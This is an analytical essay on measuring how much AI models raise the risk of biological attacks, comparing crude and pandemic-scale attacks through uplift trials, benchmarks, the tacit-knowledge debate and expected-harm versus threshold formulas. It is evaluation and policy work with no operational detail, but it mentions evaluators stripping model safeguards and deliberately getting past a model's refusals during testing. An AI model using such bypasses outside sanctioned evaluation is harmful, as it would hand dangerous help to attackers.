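Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the existing risk. In this debate, absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry's models add compared with a world without them. In the example above, the new model's marginal risk is one percentage point, and the absolute risk is six.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) assesses the marginal risk of Beam, an open-weight model. It rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which means that, compared with similar open models, Beam does not materially help attackers over defenders or expand the range of threats.

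Reflection AI tested Beam alongside 12 other open models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%. The human reference score was 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. The runner-up, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%. Beam was therefore 30 points ahead of the human reference but only 0.3 points ahead of a model that anyone could already download.

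All 13 models scored above the human reference on that test. The "Limited" rating is consistent with this because it covers only what Beam adds. A government can't use it to judge whether the 13 models together have made biological attacks more likely.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Withholding Beam would protect very little if an attacker could get the same help from GLM-5.2. A legislature deciding whether to regulate the industry needs the absolute risk, because small increases can add up ("risk creep"). Six developers could each truthfully report adding one percentage point while the success rate climbs from 10% to 16%. Marginal assessment also favours developers that follow others, because the first to reach a new level of ability is held responsible for the whole increase, while a competitor that matches it a month later is counted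 as adding almost nothing.

This problem is probably worse for crude attacks than for sophisticated ones. More models can help with less demanding tasks, so each developer can point to more competitors.

California's SB 53 limits the argument that a model adds little risk because competitors' models already provide the same help. The law's exclusion for publicly accessible information doesn't cover what those models provide, though a developer might still argue that its own contribution wasn't "material". Anthropic requires extra approval for decisions that rely heavily on the argument about competitors' models.

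### Why crude attacks are awkward to score

Relative uplift (the ratio) and absolute uplift (the difference in percentage points) can rank attacks in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

- Crude attack: success rises from 10% to 15%, which is 1.5 times the baseline and 50 more successes per 1,000 attempts.
- Sophisticated attack: success rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is 10 times the baseline and 9 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

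A company that looks for a large ratio would worry about the sophisticated attack and overlook the crude one, even though AI adds more than five times as many successes in the crude case. The total harm also depends on how many people try each kind of attack and how many people each success hurts.

The ratio of success rates with and without AI also has a ceiling, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If 25% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed 4, and if 60% succeed, it can't exceed 1.67. The easier an attack is without AI, the lower the maximum ratio, however much AI helps.

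This ceiling limited the result in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a harmless procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. After two attempts, three of the five without AI and four of the five with it had finished. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been only 1.67.

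Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that almost nobody in the control group should be able to pass a good test, because otherwise a study can't detect uplift even when it exists. This is sound advice for detecting an effect in a small study, but evaluators who follow it will choose difficult tasks, whose results will tell them more about sophisticated attacks than about crude ones. The researchers also want the task to match the threat under study, and they expect that finding a task that meets both requirements would take an immense investment.

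In their results, the measured uplift also depended on how many tries people got. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three people with it finished, a ratio of 3. After the second attempt, the ratio fell to 1.33. With five people in each group, and staff helping anyone who got stuck, this drop could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, AI mostly helped people succeed sooner, and a study that allows only one attempt will overstate AI's value to an attacker who can keep trying.

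How much AI adds also depends on the attacker's starting point. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that states may get less relative uplift than other attackers because they are already so capable. A modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms once a state combines it with specialists and advanced equipment. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. For crude attacks, that means testing people with little training on tasks they might really attempt, and publishing the success rates with and without AI so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

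### Trials on paper and on computers

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, which let Anthropic measure the most help the model could give. Biodefence experts graded the plans.

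Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report that accompanies the model, puts the score with Opus 4 at 2.53 times the control group's, just under a threshold of 2.8. Anthropic still turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical background develop biological weapons.

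In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) question how Anthropic scored the trial. The control group scored 25%, so a ratio of 2.53 means a score of about 63%, and the 2.8 threshold means 70%. Anthropic also gave a higher figure for "significant additional risk", five times the baseline, which would be 125% and is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores or publish the grading rubric.

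The ceiling would be an even bigger problem in a trial about crude attacks. If participants had to plan something simpler and the control group scored 40%, a perfect score with Claude would be only 2.5 times the baseline, so no amount of help from the model could meet the 2.8 threshold. An assessor can't apply one task's threshold to another without first checking the control group's score.

A plan's score is also not its probability of success. Raising the score from 25% to 63% does not necessarily make the attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed, since one remaining critical failure could be enough to ruin it. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. The trials do show that a model can help people organise information better than a search engine can, which could also help a crude attacker.

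Chan and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Anthropic attributes the larger effect in its own trial to better models, since RAND ran its exercise in 2023. That explanation is plausible, but two trials with different participants and graders can't establish a trend. Some of RAND's participants may also have struggled with model refusals, which Anthropic had switched off.

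*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices answered questions and wrote code for several biology benchmarks. People with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were still wrong more than four times in five. On one set of tasks requiring long written answers about virology, people with AI did no better than the control group.

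The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because the published confidence interval is for one. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When success is rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates, which is about 3.4 for an increase from 5% to 17%. When success is common, the odds ratio can be much larger. If AI raised the success rate on an easy task from 50% to 80%, people would be 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but the odds ratio would be 4. An assessor who treats the two measures as comparable could therefore exaggerate what AI adds to crude attacks.

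### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong and colleagues, who recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

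The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

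Other results favour AI slightly. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value that would mean AI has no effect.

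For crude attacks, the most interesting result is on the routine laboratory task of keeping human cells alive and growing. In the control group, 55.3% succeeded, far more than the researchers expected. With AI, 68.8% succeeded. The ratio is only 1.25, so a test based on ratios would miss the increase of 13.5 percentage points. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant when the researchers counted only participants who attended nearly every session.

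People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. That would matter if most would-be attackers give up within a few months, as Righetti estimates.

The trial could overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could do with AI. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so they did not test whether a novice could obtain either. They also divided the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. But they barred participants from asking other people for help or studying at home, which a real attacker could do. Developers have also released much newer models since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

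They also tested the wrong kind of attack for this purpose. Making a virus from its genetic sequence is closer to a sophisticated attack than to a crude one, and its difficulty explains the low completion rate. An assessor shouldn't treat 5% or 6% as the chance that a novice could carry out a crude attack with a known bacterium or toxin. The 2.62-fold upper limit on AI's effect doesn't transfer well to crude attacks either. If half of people can already do a task, AI can at most double the success rate, so a limit of 2.62 doesn't rule out any possible increase.

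### Most tests concern viruses

Anthropic says it prioritizes biological weapons partly because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. A company that counts only global harm as catastrophic has good reason to test virology first. Testing virology first suits SB 53 less well, because an attack with a non-contagious agent can also meet the law's threshold.

Published results clearly lean towards viruses. Ho and Berg list the Virology Capabilities Test among the three public benchmarks that AI companies used most in 2025, and they thought it by far the most informative of the three about real risk. Reflection AI tested Beam with a newer version of it, two tests of general biology, and the test on human pathogens, for which the company's examples are all viruses. The trial by Hong and colleagues also modelled a virus.

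Some newer tests measure more advanced skills. *ABC-Bench* (Chan et al., 2026) covers tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots, and reports that every AI agent tested beat the median human expert. An attack that requires either of those skills is not really low-sophistication, so a high score adds little to an assessment of crude attacks.

A group led by the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman designed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which suits crude attacks better. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier benchmarks concentrate on high-end threats and do not distinguish between attackers of different ability. They favor testing separately for low-skill attackers because such people are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from AI, and can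 still do substantial harm. The benchmark covers only bacteria, but it includes practical aspects of an attack that have little to do with biology, which most tests leave out.

The benchmark has 1,010 prompts. Its designers kept only those that a person could not easily answer with an ordinary search, so the internet baseline is built into the test. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the benchmark on an unnamed open model. Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, among other things.

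The model's answers were mostly accurate, averaging 7.3 out of 10, but often incomplete, averaging 4.8. About 10% were accurate, complete and dangerous enough to pass the researchers' lower threshold for uplift, and 1% passed the higher one. The researchers judged the model's risk to be relatively low, but they were concerned that it refused only about 8% of the prompts. They had deliberately tried to get past its refusals, so that figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse ordinary requests.

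Neither percentage is a probability of attack. The researchers had no control group, and nobody tried to use the answers. The average also doesn't show whether the dangerous answers concern the same task. Ackerman and his colleagues had themselves pointed out that a model could fail three-quarters of a benchmark and still answer all the questions needed for one important task. The 1% of answers above the higher threshold could matter a great deal if they all concerned the same task, but they might be useless to an attacker if they were scattered across unrelated topics.

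At least one company has used a similar approach. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon had Nemesys Insights, Ackerman's firm, test the model with 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery. The model answered 78 of them directly. Nemesys concluded that it had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's critical threshold. That wording suits this kind of test, since an attacker would need other things besides good answers. The coverage of crude attacks would be easier to trust if more than one small group of specialists had designed the tests.

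### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If making biological weapons depends on it, even excellent written advice from a chatbot may add little to what an attacker could already do.

Two scholars of weapons programmes made this case well before today's chatbots existed. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), argued that American threat assessments gave too much weight to materials and published science and too little to the skills and working relationships that laboratories rely on. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that even well-funded programmes struggled to pass expertise from one group to another, and that good management mattered as much as information.

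Critics reply that the barrier is lower than it looks. In a response to Hong and colleagues' trial, cited by Chan and colleagues, they contend that researchers overstate the importance of tacit knowledge and that current models can guide a user accurately through advanced laboratory work. Photographs and video also convey some of what used to require a teacher. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This partly supports each side, because it suggests that people learn practical skills better from demonstration than from text, but also that they can get the demonstration without knowing an expert.

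Ho and Berg agree with the sceptics that written tests don't measure "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice. Most tests also don't measure whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory. But Ho and Berg think the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also note that some tacit knowledge can be written down once somebody thinks to ask for it, and the Virology Capabilities Test was designed to cover such knowledge.

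Ho and Berg conclude that AI companies' tests do not provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do not rule it out either. A poor score is reassuring, but a model that answers well may still be unable to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. By mid-2025, models had reached or passed expert level on most public benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer provide much reassurance. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

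The laboratory trials suggest that how well people do without AI depends on the task. More than half of Hong and colleagues' control group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or AI, although that task supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic's 2024 pilot, with eight people doing basic laboratory work, found no uplift because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI also finished, with some help from staff. But fewer than 7% of the control group in the large trial completed the three central tasks.

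That low figure doesn't prove that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong information on one of the central tasks. Better models might fix that without improving anyone's physical skill. The participants also had only eight weeks.

Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is therefore probably strongest for sophisticated attacks, which need many difficult steps and several kinds of expertise. It is weaker for simple laboratory work, where beginners have done better than expected without AI. If some crude attacks need only that kind of work, a lack of tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to them, and the chance of success without AI is higher. AI could then raise that chance by a noticeable number of percentage points, even though the ratio of the chance with AI to the chance without it stayed small.

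No published trial has tested this directly. Researchers could use a harmless stand-in for the simpler work and measure how often participants succeed and how long they take. If about half the control group succeeded, they would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even then, as Ho and Berg warn, providing a working laboratory could make AI look more useful than it would be to an attacker starting from nothing, and a short trial with paid volunteers could miss what a determined person would achieve in a year.

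## Weighing crude attacks against sophisticated ones

An AI model might slightly raise the chance of success for an attack that people attempt every year, and greatly raise it for one that almost nobody attempts but that could kill millions. To judge which matters more, an assessor has to combine the number of attempts, the model's uplift and the harm from a successful attack for each class. There are two sensible ways to do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about which class matters more.

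### Two formulas

Start by dividing attacks into classes that don't overlap, such as crude attacks with non-contagious agents and attempts to start a pandemic. Each class needs an estimate of how many people try each year, how often they succeed with and without the AI model, and how much harm a success does. Then:

added expected harm = the sum, over all classes, of (attempts a year × rise in success probability × mean harm of a success)

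added exceedance frequency = the sum, over all classes, of (attempts a year × rise in success probability × probability that a success does more harm than the threshold)

Added expected harm is the number of additional deaths or injuries expected per year. Added exceedance frequency is the number of additional attacks per year that exceed a chosen harm threshold. Exceedance frequency suits the American state laws, which compare each incident with a fixed number of victims. Expected harm is closer to Google DeepMind's approach, and it includes the victims of small attacks.

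In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm as the basis for thresholds that all developers could share. They calculate illustrative figures for cyberattacks but conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a numerical limit.

Developers rarely publish the numbers that either formula needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' capability thresholds don't express risk as a likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, because its thresholds contain no probabilities.

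### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. It counts only deaths, although a calculation for the state laws would have to include serious injuries.

| | Crude class | Pandemic class |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without AI → with AI | 10% → 15% | 1% → 3% |
| Deaths from a successful attack | 5 (90% of successes), 100 (9.9%) or 5,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (90% of successes) or 10 million (10%) |
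| Mean deaths from a successful attack | 19.4 | 1,001,800 |

In the crude class, AI adds 1 × 0.05, or 0.05 successful attacks a year. In the pandemic class, it adds 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. Multiplying each figure by the mean deaths per successful attack gives the added expected deaths a year. Multiplying it instead by the share of successful attacks with death tolls above a threshold gives the added exceedance frequency.

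| What AI adds each year | Crude class | Pandemic class | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that kill more than 50 people | 0.005 | 0.0002 | Crude, by 25 times |
| Attacks that kill more than 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | Pandemic, by 4 times |
| Attacks that kill more than 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | Crude, by 2.5 times |
| Attacks that kill more than 10,000 | 0 | 0.00002 | Pandemic |
| Expected deaths | About 1 | About 200 | Pandemic, by about 200 times |

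With a threshold of fifty deaths, crude attacks look like the main problem, because AI adds one attack at least that deadly every 200 years in the crude class and one every 5,000 years in the pandemic class. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the pandemic class looks like the larger problem, and it also accounts for far more expected deaths.

The order reverses again at 3,000 because most successful attacks in the pandemic class kill only 2,000 people. This happens partly because the example uses so few possible death tolls, but more realistic distributions can also cross more than once. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to "thousands" of people. In this example, which class appears more dangerous depends on whether that means one thousand or three thousand.

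### How wrong the inputs can be

The hardest input to defend is how often someone attempts to start a pandemic. Each attempt adds 0.02 × 1,001,800, or about 20,000, expected deaths, while the crude class adds about one a year. The two classes would therefore add the same expected deaths if someone attempted to start a pandemic about once in 20,000 years, compared with once in 100 years in the example.

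An assessor who doubts the figure of 0.01 attempts a year can instead ask whether attempts could be 200 times rarer than that, which is easier to judge. But smaller errors in several inputs can multiply to a factor of 200. If the assessor has overestimated the number of attempts, the uplift and the chance of ten million deaths by a factor of six each, the pandemic class adds about 0.94 deaths a year, slightly fewer than the crude class.

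The next table varies only the chance that a successful attack in the pandemic class kills ten million people. The other successful attacks still kill 2,000 each.

| Chance of 10 million deaths | Added expected deaths a year, pandemic class | Added attacks a year with more than 50 deaths, pandemic class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

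Expected deaths fall 500-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, but the exceedance frequency doesn't change. The pandemic class adds more expected deaths than the crude class as long as at least one in about 3,500 successful pandemic attacks kills ten million people.

The comparison also depends on how often crude attacks kill thousands of people. If one in 250 successful crude attacks killed 5,000 people, rather than one in 1,000, the two classes would be equal at the threshold of 1,000 deaths. The historical record is far too short to distinguish between those rates.

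These inputs are not especially alarming, since they imply one attack with ten million deaths every 100,000 years without AI. Righetti puts the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15% without AI, which is 150 times the annual chance implied by these inputs. Using his estimate would make the gap between the classes in expected deaths much larger.

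### More attackers, or different ones

Both formulas assume that AI changes only the chance of success. If it also leads more people to try, or makes successful attacks worse, the assessor needs the more general version that Anterola and colleagues give:

added expected harm = the sum, over all classes, of (attempts × success probability × mean harm, all with AI) − (attempts × success probability × mean harm, all without AI)

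For added exceedance frequency, replace mean harm with the probability of exceeding the threshold, as before.

Suppose AI raises a crude attack's chance of success from 10% to 15% and also doubles attempts from one to two a year. Expected successful attacks would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 a year, an increase of 0.20, compared with 0.05 if the number of attempts stayed the same. The increase is four times as large because the additional attempt adds its full 15% chance of success, while the attempt that would have happened anyway adds only five percentage points. Multiplying the uplift measured in a laboratory by the historical number of attempts would therefore miss three-quarters of the increase.

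The number of attempts can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. An assessor who attributed such a rise to AI would greatly exaggerate the model's effect.

The simpler formulas fail when nobody would attempt an attack without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) discusses this problem for cyberattacks, where the baseline number of attackers and attempts could both be zero. Multiplying the rise in the chance of success by zero attempts gives an added harm of zero, whereas the general version correctly attributes all the harm to AI.

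AI could also lead some attackers to switch from crude attacks to more sophisticated ones. Suppose one crude attacker in a hundred tries to start a pandemic instead. Crude attempts fall from 1 to 0.99 a year, and pandemic attempts rise from 0.01 to 0.02. Crude attacks still add almost one expected death a year, but expected deaths from pandemic attempts rise from about 200 to 500 a year. The switch therefore adds about 300 expected deaths a year, though it would hardly show in statistics on crude attacks.

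That calculation assumes the new attackers are as capable as those who would have attempted a pandemic anyway, which is doubtful. If their chance of success is only 1%, each switch from a crude attack to a pandemic attempt still adds about 10,000 expected deaths. But the switch makes an attack with more than fifty deaths less likely, because a crude attempt with AI has a 1.5% chance of killing that many. An assessor who counted only attacks above fifty deaths would therefore record the switch as an improvement.

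Attackers could also switch from pandemic attacks to crude ones. If safeguards led everyone in the pandemic class to do this, the switch would prevent about 300 expected deaths a year and cause about 0.03. A small rise in crude attacks might therefore mean that safeguards against pandemics are working, although it could equally mean that safeguards against crude attacks are failing.

An attack's potential harm and its chance of success can also affect each other. Walsh points out that choosing a more harmful agent may make an attack harder to carry out, and that severe or unusual illness may prompt a stronger public health response. An assessor who raises the harm estimate for a more ambitious attack should therefore check whether to lower the estimated success rate.

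Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases a model by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor. The factor is one for a model that the public can use through the company's own systems, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. Applying the same factor to every class changes the totals but not the ranking. If safeguards stop beginners more often than specialists, each class would need its own factor.

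### Expected harm and the guessed tail

The main objection to using expected harm is that its least certain input can determine the result. In the example, the chance of ten million deaths accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths in the pandemic class, and nobody could confirm or refute that probability from the record of past attacks.

Published estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill on average also depend heavily on the largest epidemics. Righetti compared several sources, and most gave an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths reduced the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Epidemics that large would exceed any that a terrorist has caused or that most forecasters expect one to cause.

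This also makes the result easy to manipulate. A developer that wanted a reassuring figure could lower its estimate of the chance of ten million deaths from 10% to 0.1%, and the added expected deaths would fall from 200 a year to 2.4. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for a strict rule.

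One possible remedy is to ignore very unlikely outcomes, such as any that AI is expected to add less than once in 10,000 years. In the example, this cutoff removes both the ten-million-death pandemic and the crude attack that kills 5,000. The remaining outcomes add 0.72 expected deaths a year in the crude class and 0.36 in the pandemic class, so crude attacks now look worse.

But whether a risk passes the cutoff depends on how the assessor describes it. AI adds one successful pandemic-class attack every 5,000 years, which is frequent enough to count. Part of this risk falls below the cutoff only when the assessor splits it by death toll. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) identifies this dependence on how people group outcomes as a drawback of ignoring remote possibilities. Under such a rule, the severity of the ignored outcomes also makes no difference, so a risk of ten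 million deaths and an equal risk of ten billion would both count as nothing.

A very low estimate doesn't justify ignoring the tail either, because the person who made it could be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for experts' mistakes, and that for a non-expert this possibility may make up most of the risk. Suppose an expert estimates one attempt to start a pandemic every million years. The assessor is 99% sure that the expert is right, but sees a 1% chance that the true rate is one every hundred years. The weighted average is about one attempt every 10,000 years, almost all of it from the chance that the expert is wrong. At that rate, the pandemic class still adds about twice as many expected deaths as the crude class.

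Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when experts can't agree on probabilities, or even on which model to use. A single expected-harm figure then leaves out most of what an assessor would want to know. Calculating the figure across the whole range of plausible inputs is more useful because it shows whether the ranking changes. In the example, the pandemic class stays ahead if the estimate of its expected deaths is 100 times too high, but not if it is 1,000 times too high. This shows anyone who disputes the ranking how large an error they would have to argue for.

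### What a fixed threshold leaves out

Exceedance frequency avoids much of this trouble because the size of the largest attack hardly matters once it passes the threshold. An assessor using a threshold of fifty deaths doesn't need to decide whether a pandemic would kill two thousand people or ten million.

The exceedance frequency counts an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million as one event each, because both exceed the threshold. A measure that cut a pandemic's toll from 60 million deaths to 60,000 would save nearly everyone who would have died, but it would leave the frequency unchanged. Reducing the toll of a crude attack from 60 deaths to 45 would look like a complete success because the attack would fall below the threshold.

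Harm below the threshold also goes uncounted, as it does under the state laws. In the example, this excludes 90% of successful crude attacks.

Using several thresholds helps. Engineers who study industrial accidents plot the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people (the exceedance frequency) against N, which gives an F-N curve. Regulators can draw a criterion line on the same graph to show how often they will tolerate accidents of each size or larger.

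Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one point for such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based its criteria on the risks from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged only just tolerable after improvements, so its limit, like California's figure of fifty, depends considerably on a political judgement.

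HSE warns that the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, so an AI developer shouldn't adopt the number, but the method is still useful for comparing the two classes. Suppose a line starts at HSE's point and requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare. At their worst points, the crude class in the example exceeds the line by a factor of 50 and the pandemic class by a factor of 20,000. The pandemic class therefore ranks higher, as it does in expected deaths. A steeper line would widen the gap, because a steep slope builds in extra aversion to accidents with many deaths, as the consultancy Risktec explains in *Societal risk criteria*.

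*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues, however, that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the example of two systems, one that kills 10 people once every 10 years and another that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit of a line that allows accidents with n or more deaths 1/n times a year.

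The two systems are each exactly at the limit, so together they should be exactly at a limit doubled to cover both. But together they cause accidents with ten or more deaths only 0.11 times a year, which is 55% of the 0.2 that the doubled limit allows. If the assessor keeps the original limit of 0.1, the combined risk exceeds it. The verdict therefore depends on whether the assessor considers the systems separately or together, though the same number of people die either way. A developer could exploit this by choosing how to group its attack scenarios.

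Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents. HSE moved in a similar direction in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of chemical sites that it has since withdrawn. The guidance makes expected loss of life the preferred measure because researchers had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight. This supports using expected harm, but less strongly for pandemics than for chemical sites, where an inspector can estimate the maximum death toll of an accident.

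### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with frequency categories on one side and severity categories on the other. Each cell has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". An assessor might put crude attacks under "likely, minor" and pandemics under "very unlikely, extreme", and both could be rated "medium". In the worked example, giving them the same rating would hide a 200-fold difference in expected deaths.

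Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Crude attacks and pandemics fit this pattern. Suppose a matrix scores severity and frequency from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, while one with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 gets a low rating. But the low-rated risk has the larger product of severity and frequency, 0.14 compared with 0.09.

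The problem Cox described may be smaller in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested his argument on twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion. The matrix ranked the real data sensibly, and the error appeared only when the researchers generated additional data points. Even so, the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

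For crude attacks, it may matter more that a risk matrix can't combine low risks into a medium one, however many there are, a limitation that Vatanpour and colleagues quote from an international standard. Twelve small attacks in a year would therefore get twelve low ratings.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A measure of expected harm counts ten million deaths in one pandemic the same as ten million deaths spread over many small attacks. Many people would consider the pandemic worse, because a society might not recover from it. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes pandemics in which so many essential workers die or refuse to work that food, water and power supplies fail. It estimates that three billion people would starve if industrial fertiliser production and distribution stopped.

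An assessor should include those three billion deaths in the mean harm before considering any extra weight. Extra weight is for harms beyond the deaths themselves, such as the loss of institutions or of future generations. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for things like irreversible effects on future generations.

One way to give deadlier attacks extra weight is to raise the number of deaths to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, the pandemic class in the example is about 1,700 times as bad as the crude class, instead of about 200 times. The pandemic class is worse either way, so the choice of weight would matter only if pandemic attempts were much rarer. The two classes would be equally bad if there were about one pandemic attempt in 170,000 years with the extra weight, or one in 20,000 years without it.

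However, a power function gives some extra weight to every large attack, including those from which society could recover. The ten-million-death pandemic in the example would be a disaster, but probably not an irrecoverable one, since governments, hospitals and food supplies survived a higher toll from COVID-19. If the extra weight is meant to reflect irrecoverable harm, it makes more sense to add a large weight only above the level of harm at which recovery becomes doubtful, although nobody knows where that level is.

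A stricter rule would give irrecoverable harm absolute priority. This avoids choosing a weight, but a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse would then outrank thousands of certain deaths from crude attacks. Few governments would accept that, and every decision would again depend on the least certain estimate.

### Better evidence about smaller attacks

Past attacks provide some evidence for estimating the harm from crude attacks and none for pandemic attacks. It is reasonable to trust the estimates for crude attacks more, but that doesn't justify giving their victims more weight. A precise estimate of one death a year is still lower than an uncertain estimate of 2 to 20,000.

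The advantage is also too small to help a company that releases several models a year. In the example, AI raises successful crude attacks from one every ten years to about one every seven. An analyst using only the record of successful attacks would need roughly 300 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. For the pandemic class, the same test would take more than 20,000 years.

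Attempts are better evidence than successes because they are more frequent. If AI doubled crude attempts from one to two a year, an analyst with a complete record would have a good chance of noticing the increase within about ten years.

This evidence could also improve estimates for the pandemic class. The general formula depends on whether a better chance of success attracts more attackers, and records of crude attempts are the most likely place to find out. The answer might not fully apply to pandemics, since someone willing to poison a restaurant may have no wish to start one. But it would be better supported than the guess the pandemic calculation now uses.

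## Deciding how crude attacks count

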